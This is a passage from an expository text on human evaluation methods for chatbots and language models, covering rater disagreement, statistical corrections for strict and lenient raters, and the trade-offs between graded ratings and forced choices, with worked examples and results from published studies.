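For overall quality, the four groups' ratings showed differences between chatbots of about the same size, but their choices did not. Across all eight dimensions, ratings were more stable than choices. When Finch and colleagues compared the sizes for each pair of chatbots, leaving out the developers, the sizes from two groups' ratings rarely differed by more than 0.2. They recommend ratings for this reason. However, the measures for ratings and choices aren't on exactly the same scale, and four chatbots make only six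 pairs, so the evidence is moderate and doesn't establish a general rule.

The developers' ratings differed most from the other groups' on grammaticality and informativeness, which may reflect their expertise or just the habits of three people. On consistency, the two groups of lay outsiders gave the most similar ratings in both formats, while students who had taken part in the chats saw little difference between the chatbots. Finch and colleagues therefore recommend outsiders for rating factual dimensions.

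In *Whose Gold?*, experts and crowdworkers ranked six models in the same order. That match is weaker evidence than it seems that the groups judge alike, partly because some of the models were far apart in quality. When the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups still picked opposite winners in 9.2% of comparisons. The study estimates that switching from one group to the other would change a six-model ranking 28% of the time and a ten-model ranking 86%.

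### Is disagreement an error or a matter of taste?

Training should reduce disagreements that arise because a rater has made a mistake. If one rater says that the Monday reply is consistent, another can point out that it contradicts the earlier statement about closing days, and the first will probably change the score. But if one rater enjoys a playful reply and another prefers a plain one, neither has made a mistake. Training them to give the same engagingness score would hide a difference in taste that probably exists among real users too.

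Other disagreements arise because the task doesn't say what the user needs. A chatbot asked to "tell me about the museum" could reply with one sentence or a page of history. Raters who imagine a hurried tourist will prefer a different reply from those who imagine a student writing an essay. More training in the scale won't help, but telling raters what the user needs may.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined disagreements in datasets where people had compared language models' responses. They sorted the causes into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from factors such as unclear tasks or the style of the response, which contradicts the common assumption that disagreement is random noise. Some disagreements can still come from a rater's mistake, such as rewarding an attractive style while overlooking a factual error.

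Researchers can often tell whether a score reflects an error or the rater's taste by asking the rater for a reason and then showing them the relevant part of the conversation. If the rater withdraws the score, it was probably an error. If the rater keeps it and gives the same reply a similar score a week later, taste is more likely, although a persistent misunderstanding would look the same until someone asks for the reason.

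How researchers train and screen raters should also depend on whether disagreement reflects mistakes or taste. For consistency, it makes sense to teach the correct scores and exclude raters who keep getting clear cases wrong. For engagingness, training should explain the question without teaching the answers, and screening should test only whether raters understood the question and read the conversation. Excluding raters who disagree with the majority about engagingness would remove minority tastes and make the remaining scores look more certain than they are.

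Researchers who exclude raters can report the results with and without them. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate quality-control team could remove annotators who failed attention checks or had low agreement with others, and it removed one. Restoring that annotator's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%. The change could be much larger with a rejection rate like Ji and colleagues' 44%.

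## Correcting scores for strict and lenient raters

Suppose rater 1 gives a reply from chatbot A a 4 and a reply from chatbot B a 3. Rater 2 gives the same reply from B a 2 and a reply from chatbot C a 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 4 | 3 | |
| Rater 2 | | 2 | 1 |
| Raw average | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

On the raw averages, A scores three points higher than C. But both raters scored B's reply, and rater 2 gave it one point less, so rater 2 seems to be one point stricter. Adding one point to rater 2's scores raises C to 2 and reduces A's lead to two points.

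The correction works only because the raters have a reply in common. If rater 2 had scored C and D instead, giving them a 2 and a 1, the two raters might be equally strict, with A two points better than C. Or rater 2 might be two points stricter, with A and C equally good. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, and more scores wouldn't help if the raters still had no reply in common. Raters can also score the same chatbot, B, after separate conversations with it. A one-point difference could then come from the conversations, so estimating severity takes several conversations.

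Correcting also adds noise. The raw lead uses two scores (4 − 1), while the corrected lead uses four (4 − 3 + 2 − 1). If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the error in the lead rises from about 1.4 points to 2. The correction is worthwhile only if the raters' severity differs by more than about 1.4 points with one shared reply, or half a point with eight.

### Standardising each rater's scores

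The simplest correction for a whole study expresses each score relative to the rater's other scores:

z = (score − rater's average) ÷ standard deviation of the rater's scores

Converting each rater's scores to z-scores gives every rater an average of 0 and the same spread, so neither strict raters nor those who favour extreme scores disproportionately affect the results. *ELQA* (2022), which evaluated answers to questions about English, standardised each rater's scores separately for each criterion. This makes sense because a rater can be strict about one quality and lenient about another.

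Standardising assumes that all raters saw equally good material. When rater 1 scores only A and B and rater 2 scores only C and D, it makes A equal to C and B equal to D, although nothing in the data shows that they are. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, gives another example with scores from 0 to 100. A score of 50 becomes a z-score of 0.39 if the rater's other scores are 0, 25 and 75, but −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100. The rater may be lenient in the second case, or may just have seen better translations.

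Knowles checked how much this matters in rankings from an annual machine translation competition. If standardising removed only differences between raters, deleting the worst system's scores would leave the others in the same order. The order changed in 4 of 21 rankings when annotators judged isolated sentences and nearly every batch included every system. It changed in 18 of 25 when they judged sentences within documents and a batch often left out many systems. Many of the changes were small, such as two similar systems swapping places.

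Standardising also works badly for raters who give few scores. If a rater gives only two scores and they differ, they always become 0.71 and −0.71, so a 5 and a 1 are treated the same as a 4 and a 3. This is a serious problem for chatbot studies in which each person has only two or three conversations.

### Quality plus bias

Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, proposed a correction that estimates the chatbots' quality and the raters' biases together. Their model for scores from 1 to 4 is:

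score = M + B + random error

Each score is M + B plus a random error, where M is the chatbot's quality and B is the rater's bias, which is positive for lenient raters and negative for strict ones. The error follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

The model is Bayesian, so it also needs priors, which describe what values are plausible before anyone sees the scores. The prior for each rater's bias is a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The prior for quality is vaguer. It is also a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but its average is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 4.

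Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the scores, given particular values of M and B, by the prior probability of those values. With normal distributions, and treating all levels of quality as equally plausible beforehand, the most probable values are those that minimise this total:

sum of (score − M − B)² + sum of B²

The first sum is large when the model fits the scores badly, and the second is large when its biases are large. The table applies this to the opening example, using the best-fitting quality for each chatbot.

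| Bias of rater 1 | Bias of rater 2 | Misfit | Squared biases | Total | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The middle row has the lowest total, so the model puts A 2.5 points above C, halfway between the raw lead and the fully corrected one. It corrects only partly because the one-point difference on B's reply could be chance. The model removes more of a rater's apparent bias as the rater gives more scores. If the chatbots' quality were known, it would remove half of that bias after one score and five-sixths after five.

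If the raters scored no responses in common, the model still produces an estimate. Because it assumes that the raters' biases are probably near zero, the estimate is close to the raw difference in scores, with wide uncertainty.

### The version for yes/no labels

Raters in the same study also marked which exchanges in a conversation were good and which were bad. A yes/no label can't follow a normal distribution, so the model predicts the probability of a "yes":

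probability of yes = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(M + B + T))

T is a turn effect, which accounts for some points in a conversation being easier than others. M, B and T have normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If all three are 0, the probability of a "yes" is 50%. A rater with a bias of 1 would say "yes" to the same exchange 73% of the time.

The corrected percentage uses M alone, with B and T set to 0. It estimates how often a rater with no bias would say "yes" at a typical turn.

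In both versions, adding a point to every chatbot's quality and subtracting a point from every rater's bias leaves the predictions unchanged. The scores therefore can't determine the overall level, which depends on the assumption that biases average about zero among that study's raters. This is a good reason not to compare corrected scores across studies. See and colleagues used the same correction as an earlier chatbot competition, but they compared their best chatbot with the competition's winner on raw scores because the corrected scores weren't comparable.

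### What changed with 41 raters

The study compared three versions of a now-obsolete chatbot, which differed only in how they searched for a reply. Greedy search picks the most probable word at each step. Beam search develops several partial replies at once, and iterative beam search repeats this while avoiding replies similar to those it has already explored. In a fourth condition, raters talked to another person. The 41 raters had about 50 conversations in each condition.

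| Condition | Raw average | Raw standard deviation | Corrected score | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.56 | 0.98 | 2.30 | 0.24 |
| Beam search | 2.67 | 0.86 | 2.70 | 0.27 |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 | 0.90 | 2.67 | 0.23 |
| Human | 3.62 | 0.71 | 3.37 | 0.22 |

The correction reversed the order of the two beam methods, but neither order is reliable. The corrected gap is 0.03 points, with an uncertainty of about 0.35 if the errors in the two scores are independent. The researchers also estimated the scores from only 150 random draws, so repeating the calculation could easily reverse the order again.

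The change was larger for greedy search, whose gap to beam search grew from 0.11 to 0.40 points, although the new gap is still only about 1.1 times the uncertainty. According to the paper, greedy search lags significantly on every measure, but the overall scores alone don't establish this. The gaps may be more certain than they look, because some of the uncertainty in the overall scores comes from raters that the conditions share. Reporting the uncertainty of each gap would have settled this. The labels for bad exchanges are stronger evidence. After correction, 54% of exchanges with greedy search were bad, compared with 27% for beam search and 32% for iterative beam search.

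The two standard deviations for greedy search, 0.98 and 0.24, measure different things, as the paper warns, so they don't show a fourfold gain in precision. The raw figure, 0.98, describes how much scores vary from one conversation to another, and it wouldn't shrink if the study had ten times as many conversations. The posterior figure, 0.24, describes how uncertain the chatbot's quality is after taking the scores into account. The comparable raw figure is the standard error of the average, 0.98 ÷ √50, or about 0.14. The corrected score therefore looks less certain than the raw average, mainly because the model includes uncertainty about each rater's bias, which the simple standard error leaves out.

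Kulikov, Lee and Cho (2019), in *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling*, used the same approach with 332 raters and 1,516 conversations. They tested 29 versions of a chatbot, so each again had only about 50 conversations. The posterior standard deviations they list for their main comparison are still between 0.16 and 0.22.

### Where the model can go wrong

The model gives each rater one constant bias. But raters can become stricter as they work, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, recommends monitoring for this. A rater may also be lenient only towards certain chatbots, such as those that make jokes. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises standard models for assuming that a rater's severity is the same for everyone being rated and doesn't depend on the order of rating.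 A simple check for changes over time is to estimate each rater's severity separately for the first and second halves of their work.

Differences in taste cause a similar problem. If one rater prefers chatbot A for its stories and another prefers chatbot B for its facts, neither is stricter, and adding a constant to each rater's scores can't make them agree.

The model also assumes that raters use the range of the scale in the same way. In the example from the section on scales, Ana gave 2s and 4s where Ben gave 1s and 5s. If both saw as many good replies as bad ones, both would average 3. The model would estimate no bias for either and would not correct Ben's wider gaps, while standardising would remove the difference. The ends of the scale can also hide a rater's bias. On a scale that ends at 4, a lenient rater might want to give an excellent conversation a 4.5 but can give only a 4, so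 the rater's bias looks smaller for good chatbots than for average ones.

Random assignment makes a correction less necessary. The study assigned search methods to raters at random, so lenient raters should on average have been spread evenly across the methods, and the correction mainly removes imbalances left by chance. But if raters choose their chatbot, or strict raters leave after a bad conversation, the raw averages can be biased no matter how many people take part. The model can reduce that bias only if enough raters score more than one chatbot.

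The priors matter most when raters have few scores. In the opening example, A's lead over C depends on how much the model expects raters to differ:

| Prior standard deviation of rater bias | A's lead over C |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 |

The 41 raters had about five conversations each, so the priors probably affected the published scores. The study fixed the standard deviations of the bias and the random error at 1. A better analysis would estimate both from the data and check whether the ranking changes under other reasonable priors.

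### Severity, difficulty and quality on one scale

The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, adds the difficulty of each dimension. Like the ordinal regression described in the section on scales, it doesn't assume that the points are equally far apart. For any two neighbouring scores:

log(probability of score k ÷ probability of score k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold for k

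"Facets" are the things that affect a score, such as the reply, the dimension and the rater. A positive severity means the rater is strict, whereas a positive B in the additive model means the rater is lenient. The threshold measures how hard it is to move from one score to the next.

Suppose a reply has a quality of 1, fluency has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5. For a rater with a severity of 0, the right-hand side is 0.5. The odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are then e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, so a rater who gives one of these two scores will give the 4 about 62% of the time. For a rater with a severity of 1, this falls to 38%. It would also fall to 38% if the first rater judged a dimension with a difficulty of 1, because severity and difficulty are on the same scale.

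The model also handles the ends of the scale better, because a lenient rater's predicted score gets closer to the maximum as quality rises but never passes it.

Researchers can give each rater separate thresholds, which helps with people like Ana and Ben. *VetScore* (2026) did this when combining people's judgements of how harmful claims in AI answers to veterinary questions could be. However, the model then has more numbers to estimate for each rater.

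*Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that researchers in the Rasch tradition require the data to fit the model, instead of adding terms to the model until it fits the data. The order of the thresholds is one check. If the threshold for a 4 is lower than the one for a 3, raters may not be using those points as intended, and the researcher should re-examine the scale before trusting the corrected scores.

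For chatbots, the main difficulty is that this form of the model gives each reply a single quality value for all dimensions. The reply recommending a Monday visit to the closed museum is fluent but inconsistent, so no single number describes it well. If the dimensions are meant to be separate, researchers should fit the model to each one or use a version that gives each reply several quality values. Either is better than ignoring rater severity, which can make dimensions look related (see the section on why scores rise and fall together).

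### Correcting OpenAI's summary ratings

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the many-facet model to ratings that OpenAI collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several language models, human writers and a method that copied the first three sentences of the article. The dataset contained 6,312 ratings of summaries of 639 articles.

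Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly strict. Rater 10 also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale. For the 371 summaries scored by at least two people, chance-corrected agreement (with partial credit for near misses) ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Many raters gave mostly 7s on these two dimensions, which lowers chance-corrected agreement.

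The correction changed which model came first. A model called T5 had the highest raw average, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, above T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw ranking was misleading because some models had lenient raters and others had strict ones.

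The data don't fully support that explanation. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater who was equally strict with every source would have lowered all 19 by about the same amount, which should have changed the ranking very little. Raters may have been stricter with some sources than with others. The estimates do vary in this way, but many come from small samples.

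The way the researchers fitted the model could also explain the new order. They couldn't estimate a single model for all the sources, so they fitted one for each. If the raters of one source all give low scores, its model can't separate the quality of the source from the strictness of the raters. The paper doesn't describe a step that puts the 19 sets of results on a common scale, and without one, comparing their averages is risky.

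Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reasonably call the work a proof of concept. It shows that the statistical model can find unusual raters, such as rater 10, whom a project manager could then retrain, but not that the models trained with human feedback wrote the best summaries.

### Planning for the correction

Researchers can reduce the effect of rater severity by planning who rates what. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated many small studies by drawing from nearly 140,000 ratings of translations. They measured how often a repeat study would confirm the order of every pair of systems that the first study had found significantly different. For English to German, this happened roughly twice as often when the same rater scored every system's translation of a document as when raters were assigned without restriction.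 Standardising scores also helped, but mostly in studies that hadn't grouped the work this way or had divided it very unevenly among raters, so Riley and colleagues recommend it only weakly.

A chatbot study can have each rater score every chatbot's reply to the same message. For live conversations, each rater can talk to every chatbot in random order, as the workers in Ji and colleagues' study did.

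If there are too many chatbots for that, all raters can first score a small shared set of replies. Knowles suggests using each rater's average and standard deviation on this set to standardise the rest of their scores. Differences in the quality of the other replies each rater sees then don't distort the correction, as long as each rater keeps using the scale as they did on the shared set. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, examined shared sets from the 2022 translation competition and found that annotators used the 0 to 100 scale very differently even for the same translations.

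Shared items also help when language models do the scoring. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score Portuguese essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Calibrating a model on 30 to 100 essays with human scores removed most of the error that calibration could fix, but the models still disagreed with people about individual essays.

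Severity also changed by up to 133 points whenever a newer version replaced a model. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes.

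## Scoring one response or choosing between two

A forced choice removes the effect of a rater's general severity without statistical correction, because the same person judges both replies. A strict rater who would give two replies a 3 and a 2 picks the same winner as a lenient rater who would give them a 5 and a 4. A forced choice doesn't remove the effect of other habits, so a rater who dislikes jokes will be biased against a joking chatbot in either format.

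But a forced choice doesn't show how good the replies are. Two chatbots can split the votes 57 to 43 whether both are excellent or both are terrible. In the example from the section on scales, chatbot B would win about 70% of choices against chatbot A if raters picked whichever reply they would score higher and split ties evenly. That win rate wouldn't show that 30% of B's replies deserved the lowest score.

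A choice between two responses also doesn't show how much better one is than the other. A chatbot that gives slightly better advice than its rival nine times out of ten, and dangerous advice the tenth time, would win 90% of its comparisons. Nor does a choice show the rater's reason unless researchers ask for it, as Smith and colleagues did by having workers write a short justification.

### From scores to win rates

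Graded ratings and forced choices are mathematically linked if we make some assumptions. Suppose a rater's impression of a reply is the chatbot's average quality, plus the rater's leniency, plus random variation that follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation for both chatbots. The rater picks the reply with the better impression. Leniency is the same on both sides and drops out, which leaves:

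win rate of A = Φ((average of A − average of B) ÷ (standard deviation × √2))

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. The formula includes √2 because both replies vary. If two chatbots average 3.8 and 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8, then 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × √2) is about 0.18, and the better chatbot wins about 57% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952, uses a slightly different curve and gives each chatbot a single strength:

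probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

A difference in strength of 0.28 also gives a win rate of 57%. The model can combine results from different pairs. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the model predicts odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 for A against C, or a win rate of 69%. Researchers can therefore rank many chatbots without comparing every pair. But adding a point to every chatbot's strength doesn't change the predictions, so the strengths can't show whether any chatbot is good.

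### How many judgements each format needs

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3.6 and 3.8, at the usual 5% significance level. The approximate formulas are:

choices = 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ (win rate − 0.5)²

ratings per chatbot = 2 × 7.84 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

They give about 400 choices or 250 ratings per chatbot. (The numbers in the first section are smaller because they are the sample sizes at which a given win rate just becomes significant. A study of that size would miss the difference about half the time.) Raters would read 800 replies to make the choices and 500 to give the ratings. Choosing is less efficient here because a choice doesn't record how much better one reply is.

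Suppose rater severity, or how harshly a rater scores, accounts for half of the variance in the scores. It doesn't affect the choices, because the same rater judges both responses, so the win rate rises to 60% and 200 choices are enough. The number of ratings needed depends on which raters give them.

| Source of variation | Choices | Ratings per chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No differences in severity | 400 | 250 |
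| Half from severity, different raters for each chatbot | 200 | 250 |
| Half from severity, every rater scores both chatbots | 200 | 125 |

In the last row, the researcher compares each rater's two scores, so the rater's severity cancels out there too. Much of the advantage people attribute to choosing therefore comes from having the same person judge both chatbots. A study with graded ratings can also do this.

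All these idealised figures assume that judgements are independent, that both chatbots vary equally, that the scale has no ceiling, and that raters form the same impression of a reply whether they see it alone or beside another. The last assumption is the most doubtful, as the results on length below suggest.

### Ties

Researchers who allow ties have to decide how to count them. If a chatbot wins 30 comparisons, ties 60 and loses 10, its win rate is 75% without the ties and 60% if each tie counts as half a win. Reporting all three counts lets readers calculate either rate.

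In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of assistant responses and choose whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Annotators could also say that neither was valid, but they could not choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to commit to a preference and look harder for differences. Averaging the annotators' answers still produced ties, because the average rounded to zero for 22% of pairs.

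Under the guidelines, annotators also had to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. Some of the slight preferences in the data may therefore reflect this rule instead of the annotators' own taste. A tie option would have separated these cases from slight preferences based on taste.

Forcing a choice can reveal real differences that separate scores miss. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), language models judged pairs of responses in which one used a person's history appropriately and the other didn't. When the models scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the better one scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and the two tied in 35.9%. When the models had to choose, they were right 89.0% of the time, compared with the roughly 81% expected from breaking the ties at random. However, they chose the worse response in 11.0% of pairs, while separate scoring had rated it higher in only about 1%.

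*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found that neither scoring single responses nor choosing between two was consistently better for model judges, partly because many models gave every item the same score. One model that did vary its scores agreed with the reference labels more when scoring than when choosing.

### Order and strength of preference

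Raters may favour the reply they see first or last. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, they preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. But the second also received the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3% to 33.9%), and Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written it more often. Showing each pair in both orders, to different raters, would separate the effect of order from differences in quality.

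The order in which responses are shown can matter more when language models judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that model judges were more reliable when choosing between two responses than when scoring one. But when the order was not balanced, the bias it caused was 1.23 times as large as the typical difference the evaluation was meant to detect.

Graded preferences recover some of the lost information about how much better one response is. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated comparisons, they preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 cases where they had first called it much better (73.9%), and in 17 of 29 where they had called it slightly better (58.6%). The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

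Strength labels also bring back a problem that a simple choice between two responses avoids, because raters can disagree about what "much better" means. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected over 40,000 graded preferences through two companies. One company's annotators mostly chose "better", while the other's more often chose "slightly better". The second group worked on prompts in languages other than English, which may have been easier, so the responses may have differed less. But the researchers also suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently. If so, the strength labels would need a severity correction, though the choice of winner wouldn't.

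### ACUTE-Eval and the choice of question

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) introduced a method for comparing whole conversations. A rater sees two conversations side by side, with the chatbots' messages in colour and the other speakers' in grey, and answers one question about which chatbot is better. The first comparison is a test, in which the rater should prefer a conversation between two people to one with a weak chatbot. The researchers discard the work of raters who fail the test or never give reasons. They also limit each rater to a few pairs so that no one person has much influence on the results.

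To choose the questions, Li and colleagues tested 13 wordings on pairs in which a person should clearly beat a weak, repetitive chatbot. They measured agreement as the percentage of raters who gave the more popular answer, and their main experiments used the wordings with the highest agreement. The table shows some of the wordings, two of which are shortened.

| Quality | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
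| Engagingness | Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation? | 87.5% |
| Engagingness | Which speaker is more engaging to talk to? | 82.5% |
| Interestingness | If one is interesting and one boring, who is more interesting? | 86.7% |
| Interestingness | Which speaker is more boring to talk to? | 69.6% |
| Humanness | Which speaker sounds more human? | 76.9% |
| Knowledge | If one is knowledgeable and one ignorant, who is more knowledgeable? | 100% |

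Each wording got only about 20 answers, so a gap of five percentage points amounts to about one rater's answer. All the wordings for a task also used the same handpicked pair of conversations. The test can show that asking who is more boring works badly, perhaps because some raters misread the question, but it can't reliably show which of the two questions on engagingness works better.

Agreement alone is also a risky criterion for choosing how to word a question. One speaker in each pair was worse in almost every way, so raters who ignored the question and picked the better speaker would have agreed perfectly. Selecting for agreement may therefore favour wordings that lead raters to judge the speaker overall. A question about which conversation is longer would get nearly 100% agreement and measure nothing useful. Li and colleagues warn that high agreement doesn't guarantee that raters understand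 a question as intended.

A better test would add pairs in which each speaker is better at a different thing. If one speaker is knowledgeable but dull and the other is ignorant but funny, raters should choose the first when asked a good question about knowledge and the second when asked a good question about engagingness. Later studies didn't repeat the selection of question wordings. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reused wordings from ACUTE-Eval because Li and colleagues had optimised them for agreement. Smith and colleagues did the same.

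### Was ACUTE-Eval more sensitive?

Li and colleagues compared their ACUTE-Eval results with graded ratings from earlier papers. For chatbots that discussed Wikipedia topics, ACUTE-Eval found 8 significant differences in engagingness and the ratings found 6. For chatbots with personas, ACUTE-Eval found all 3 known differences in interestingness and all 3 in humanness, while the ratings found 2 of each. But in conversations between people and the persona chatbots, ACUTE-Eval found only 3 of 9 differences in engagingness, while the ratings found 5.

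It found all 9 when each chatbot talked to itself. Nobody has to talk to the chatbot in these self-chats, but they can pick up behavior that users never see. One chatbot came fourth of seven in conversations with people and last in self-chats, where its conversations quickly became unnatural. The extra significant results therefore don't all reflect differences users would notice.

The comparisons also allow a rough check of the Bradley-Terry model. In the conversations with people, the seven chatbots and the human speakers could be ranked in a single order, with no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But humans beat the second-best chatbot 65% of the time and the third-best only 52%. Under the model, humans should have beaten the third-best at least as often as the second-best. Sampling error may explain this, or raters may have judged different pairs by different criteria.

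### Five methods and three pairs of chatbots

Smith and colleagues compared five methods. Four are described in the first section: yes/no labels, final scores and two kinds of forced choice. The fifth is a forced choice between two self-chats. The questions were which chatbot the rater preferred, which was more human and which was more interesting.

All the chatbots were versions of BlenderBot. The main version had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and wrote replies of at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers expected it to beat three others: one with no minimum reply length, one with only 90 million parameters, and one with no fine-tuning (extra training) on conversations. The table gives the main version's win rate. For the methods that judged one chatbot at a time, the win rate is how often a randomly drawn result for the main version beat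 one for the other chatbot.

| Difference and question | Choice, every turn | Choice, conversations | Choice, self-chats | Yes/no, every turn | 1 to 5, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, preferred | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Length, human | 79% | 77% | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| Length, interesting | 84% | 85% | 73% | 60% | 65% |
| Size, preferred | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Size, human | 54% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
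| Size, interesting | 55% | 59% | 57% | 55% | 64% |
| Fine-tuning, preferred | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
| Fine-tuning, human | 93% | 54% | 61% | 62% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning, interesting | 85% | 59% | 64% | 60% | 70% |

No method was best for every comparison. Choices gave 73% to 85% for the difference in length, compared with 52% to 65% for the other methods. Turn-by-turn choices were best for the difference in fine-tuning, with 85% to 93%. Smith and colleagues suggest that a reply that makes little sense is most obvious to a rater who is in the middle of the conversation and can see a better reply beside it. Scores given at the end of the conversation were best for the difference in size, with 60% to 66%.

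The lead in the size comparison is uncertain, however. Each chatbot got only about 68 final scores per question, so these win rates have a standard error of about five points. An earlier comparison of self-chats also found no significant difference between the large and small models, so 49% might be accurate.

The turn-by-turn figures look higher partly because of how the researchers calculated them. They dropped the opening turns and counted a conversation as a win if the main version won most of the remaining turns. For fine-tuning, the main version won 82% of individual turns on preference, but 93% of conversations. Turn-by-turn choices would still have come first for fine-tuning without this step, but by a smaller margin. The step adds no evidence, because it combines several judgements into one. When the researchers estimated how much work each method needed for a significant result,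 they used individual turns instead.

The hours of work also matter when there are many chatbots. Choosing between two chatbots took about six hours for each pair and question, while judging one chatbot at a time took 4.4 hours per chatbot for all three questions. At those rates, comparing every pair of four chatbots on every question would take over 100 hours with choices and about 18 hours with separate judgements, though the separate judgements would include far fewer final scores. However, the scores from separate judgements depended heavily on the day they were collected, so Smith and colleagues had to evaluate all four chatbots at the same time.

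Other studies also disagree about which format is more sensitive, and *Don't Forget Your ABC's* found ratings more sensitive than comparisons.

### Better detection or a taste for length?

Smith and colleagues treat a higher win rate for the expected winner as a sign of a better method, which is reasonable if the expected winner is better. But in the length comparison, the two chatbots differed only in whether they had a minimum reply length. Seeing their replies side by side makes the difference in length obvious, and raters may simply pick the longer reply. In that case, the methods with the highest win rates would exaggerate a difference that users hardly notice.

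The chatbot with longer replies averaged 4.19 on preference and the other averaged 4.02, with standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.3. Assuming a standard deviation of 1, the formula from the start of this section predicts a win rate of 55% for the chatbot with longer replies. That is close to the 58% in the table, but raters who compared whole conversations picked the longer replies 77% of the time.

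Severity alone is unlikely to explain this gap. It would have to account for about 97% of the variance in the scores to turn a difference of 0.17 points into a win rate of 77%. The averages are uncertain, so the true difference might be as large as half a point, but severity would still have to account for about 77% of the variance. A ceiling effect may have contributed, since both averages were above 4, but the side-by-side display probably changed what raters paid attention to.

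The reasons workers gave are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Workers who chose the longer replies used words such as "information" and "detailed", while those who chose the shorter ones wrote "simple", "short" and "direct". Valuing detail is legitimate, and the longer replies also scored higher for interestingness when raters saw only one chatbot. It is unclear whether the preference would last through weeks of actual use.

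Raters who see two responses side by side don't always favour the longer one. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), the preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. However, one model wrote all the responses under the same length limit, so there was no consistently longer system to favour. A researcher could test for an effect of length by giving both chatbots the same length limit, or by padding some replies with words that add no information and seeing whether they win more often.

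### The same responses, scored and compared

If scores and preferences measured the same thing, the higher-scoring response would nearly always win a direct comparison. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found something close to this. Its annotators scored both responses for helpfulness and four other dimensions, then compared them. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference.

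In *Peering Through Preferences*, by contrast, scores and choices gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs. Thirteen crowdworkers scored single responses from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the two responses in each pair, with ties allowed. The table shows where the formats differed, and its figures for *HelpSteer2-Preference* are calculated from the published percentages.

| Result for a pair | *HelpSteer2-Preference* | *Peering Through Preferences* |
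|---|---|---|
| Equal scores, but one response preferred | About 12% | 27.5% |
| Different scores, but no preference | About 7% | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | Not reported | 14.2% |

The most common conflict in both studies was a preference between two responses with equal scores. We would expect this from a scale with only a few points, and it isn't a contradiction, because two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even though one is slightly better. The preferred response had the lower score in only 14.2% of the pairs in the second study.

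The studies also differ in ways that make agreement more likely in the first. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement in the same task, so annotators could make their preferences fit the scores they had just given. They then kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair and removed pairs with large disagreements, which raised chance-corrected agreement among annotators from 0.489 to 0.843. This filtering can give cleaner training data, but the 0.843 doesn't show how well people agree when they compare responses.

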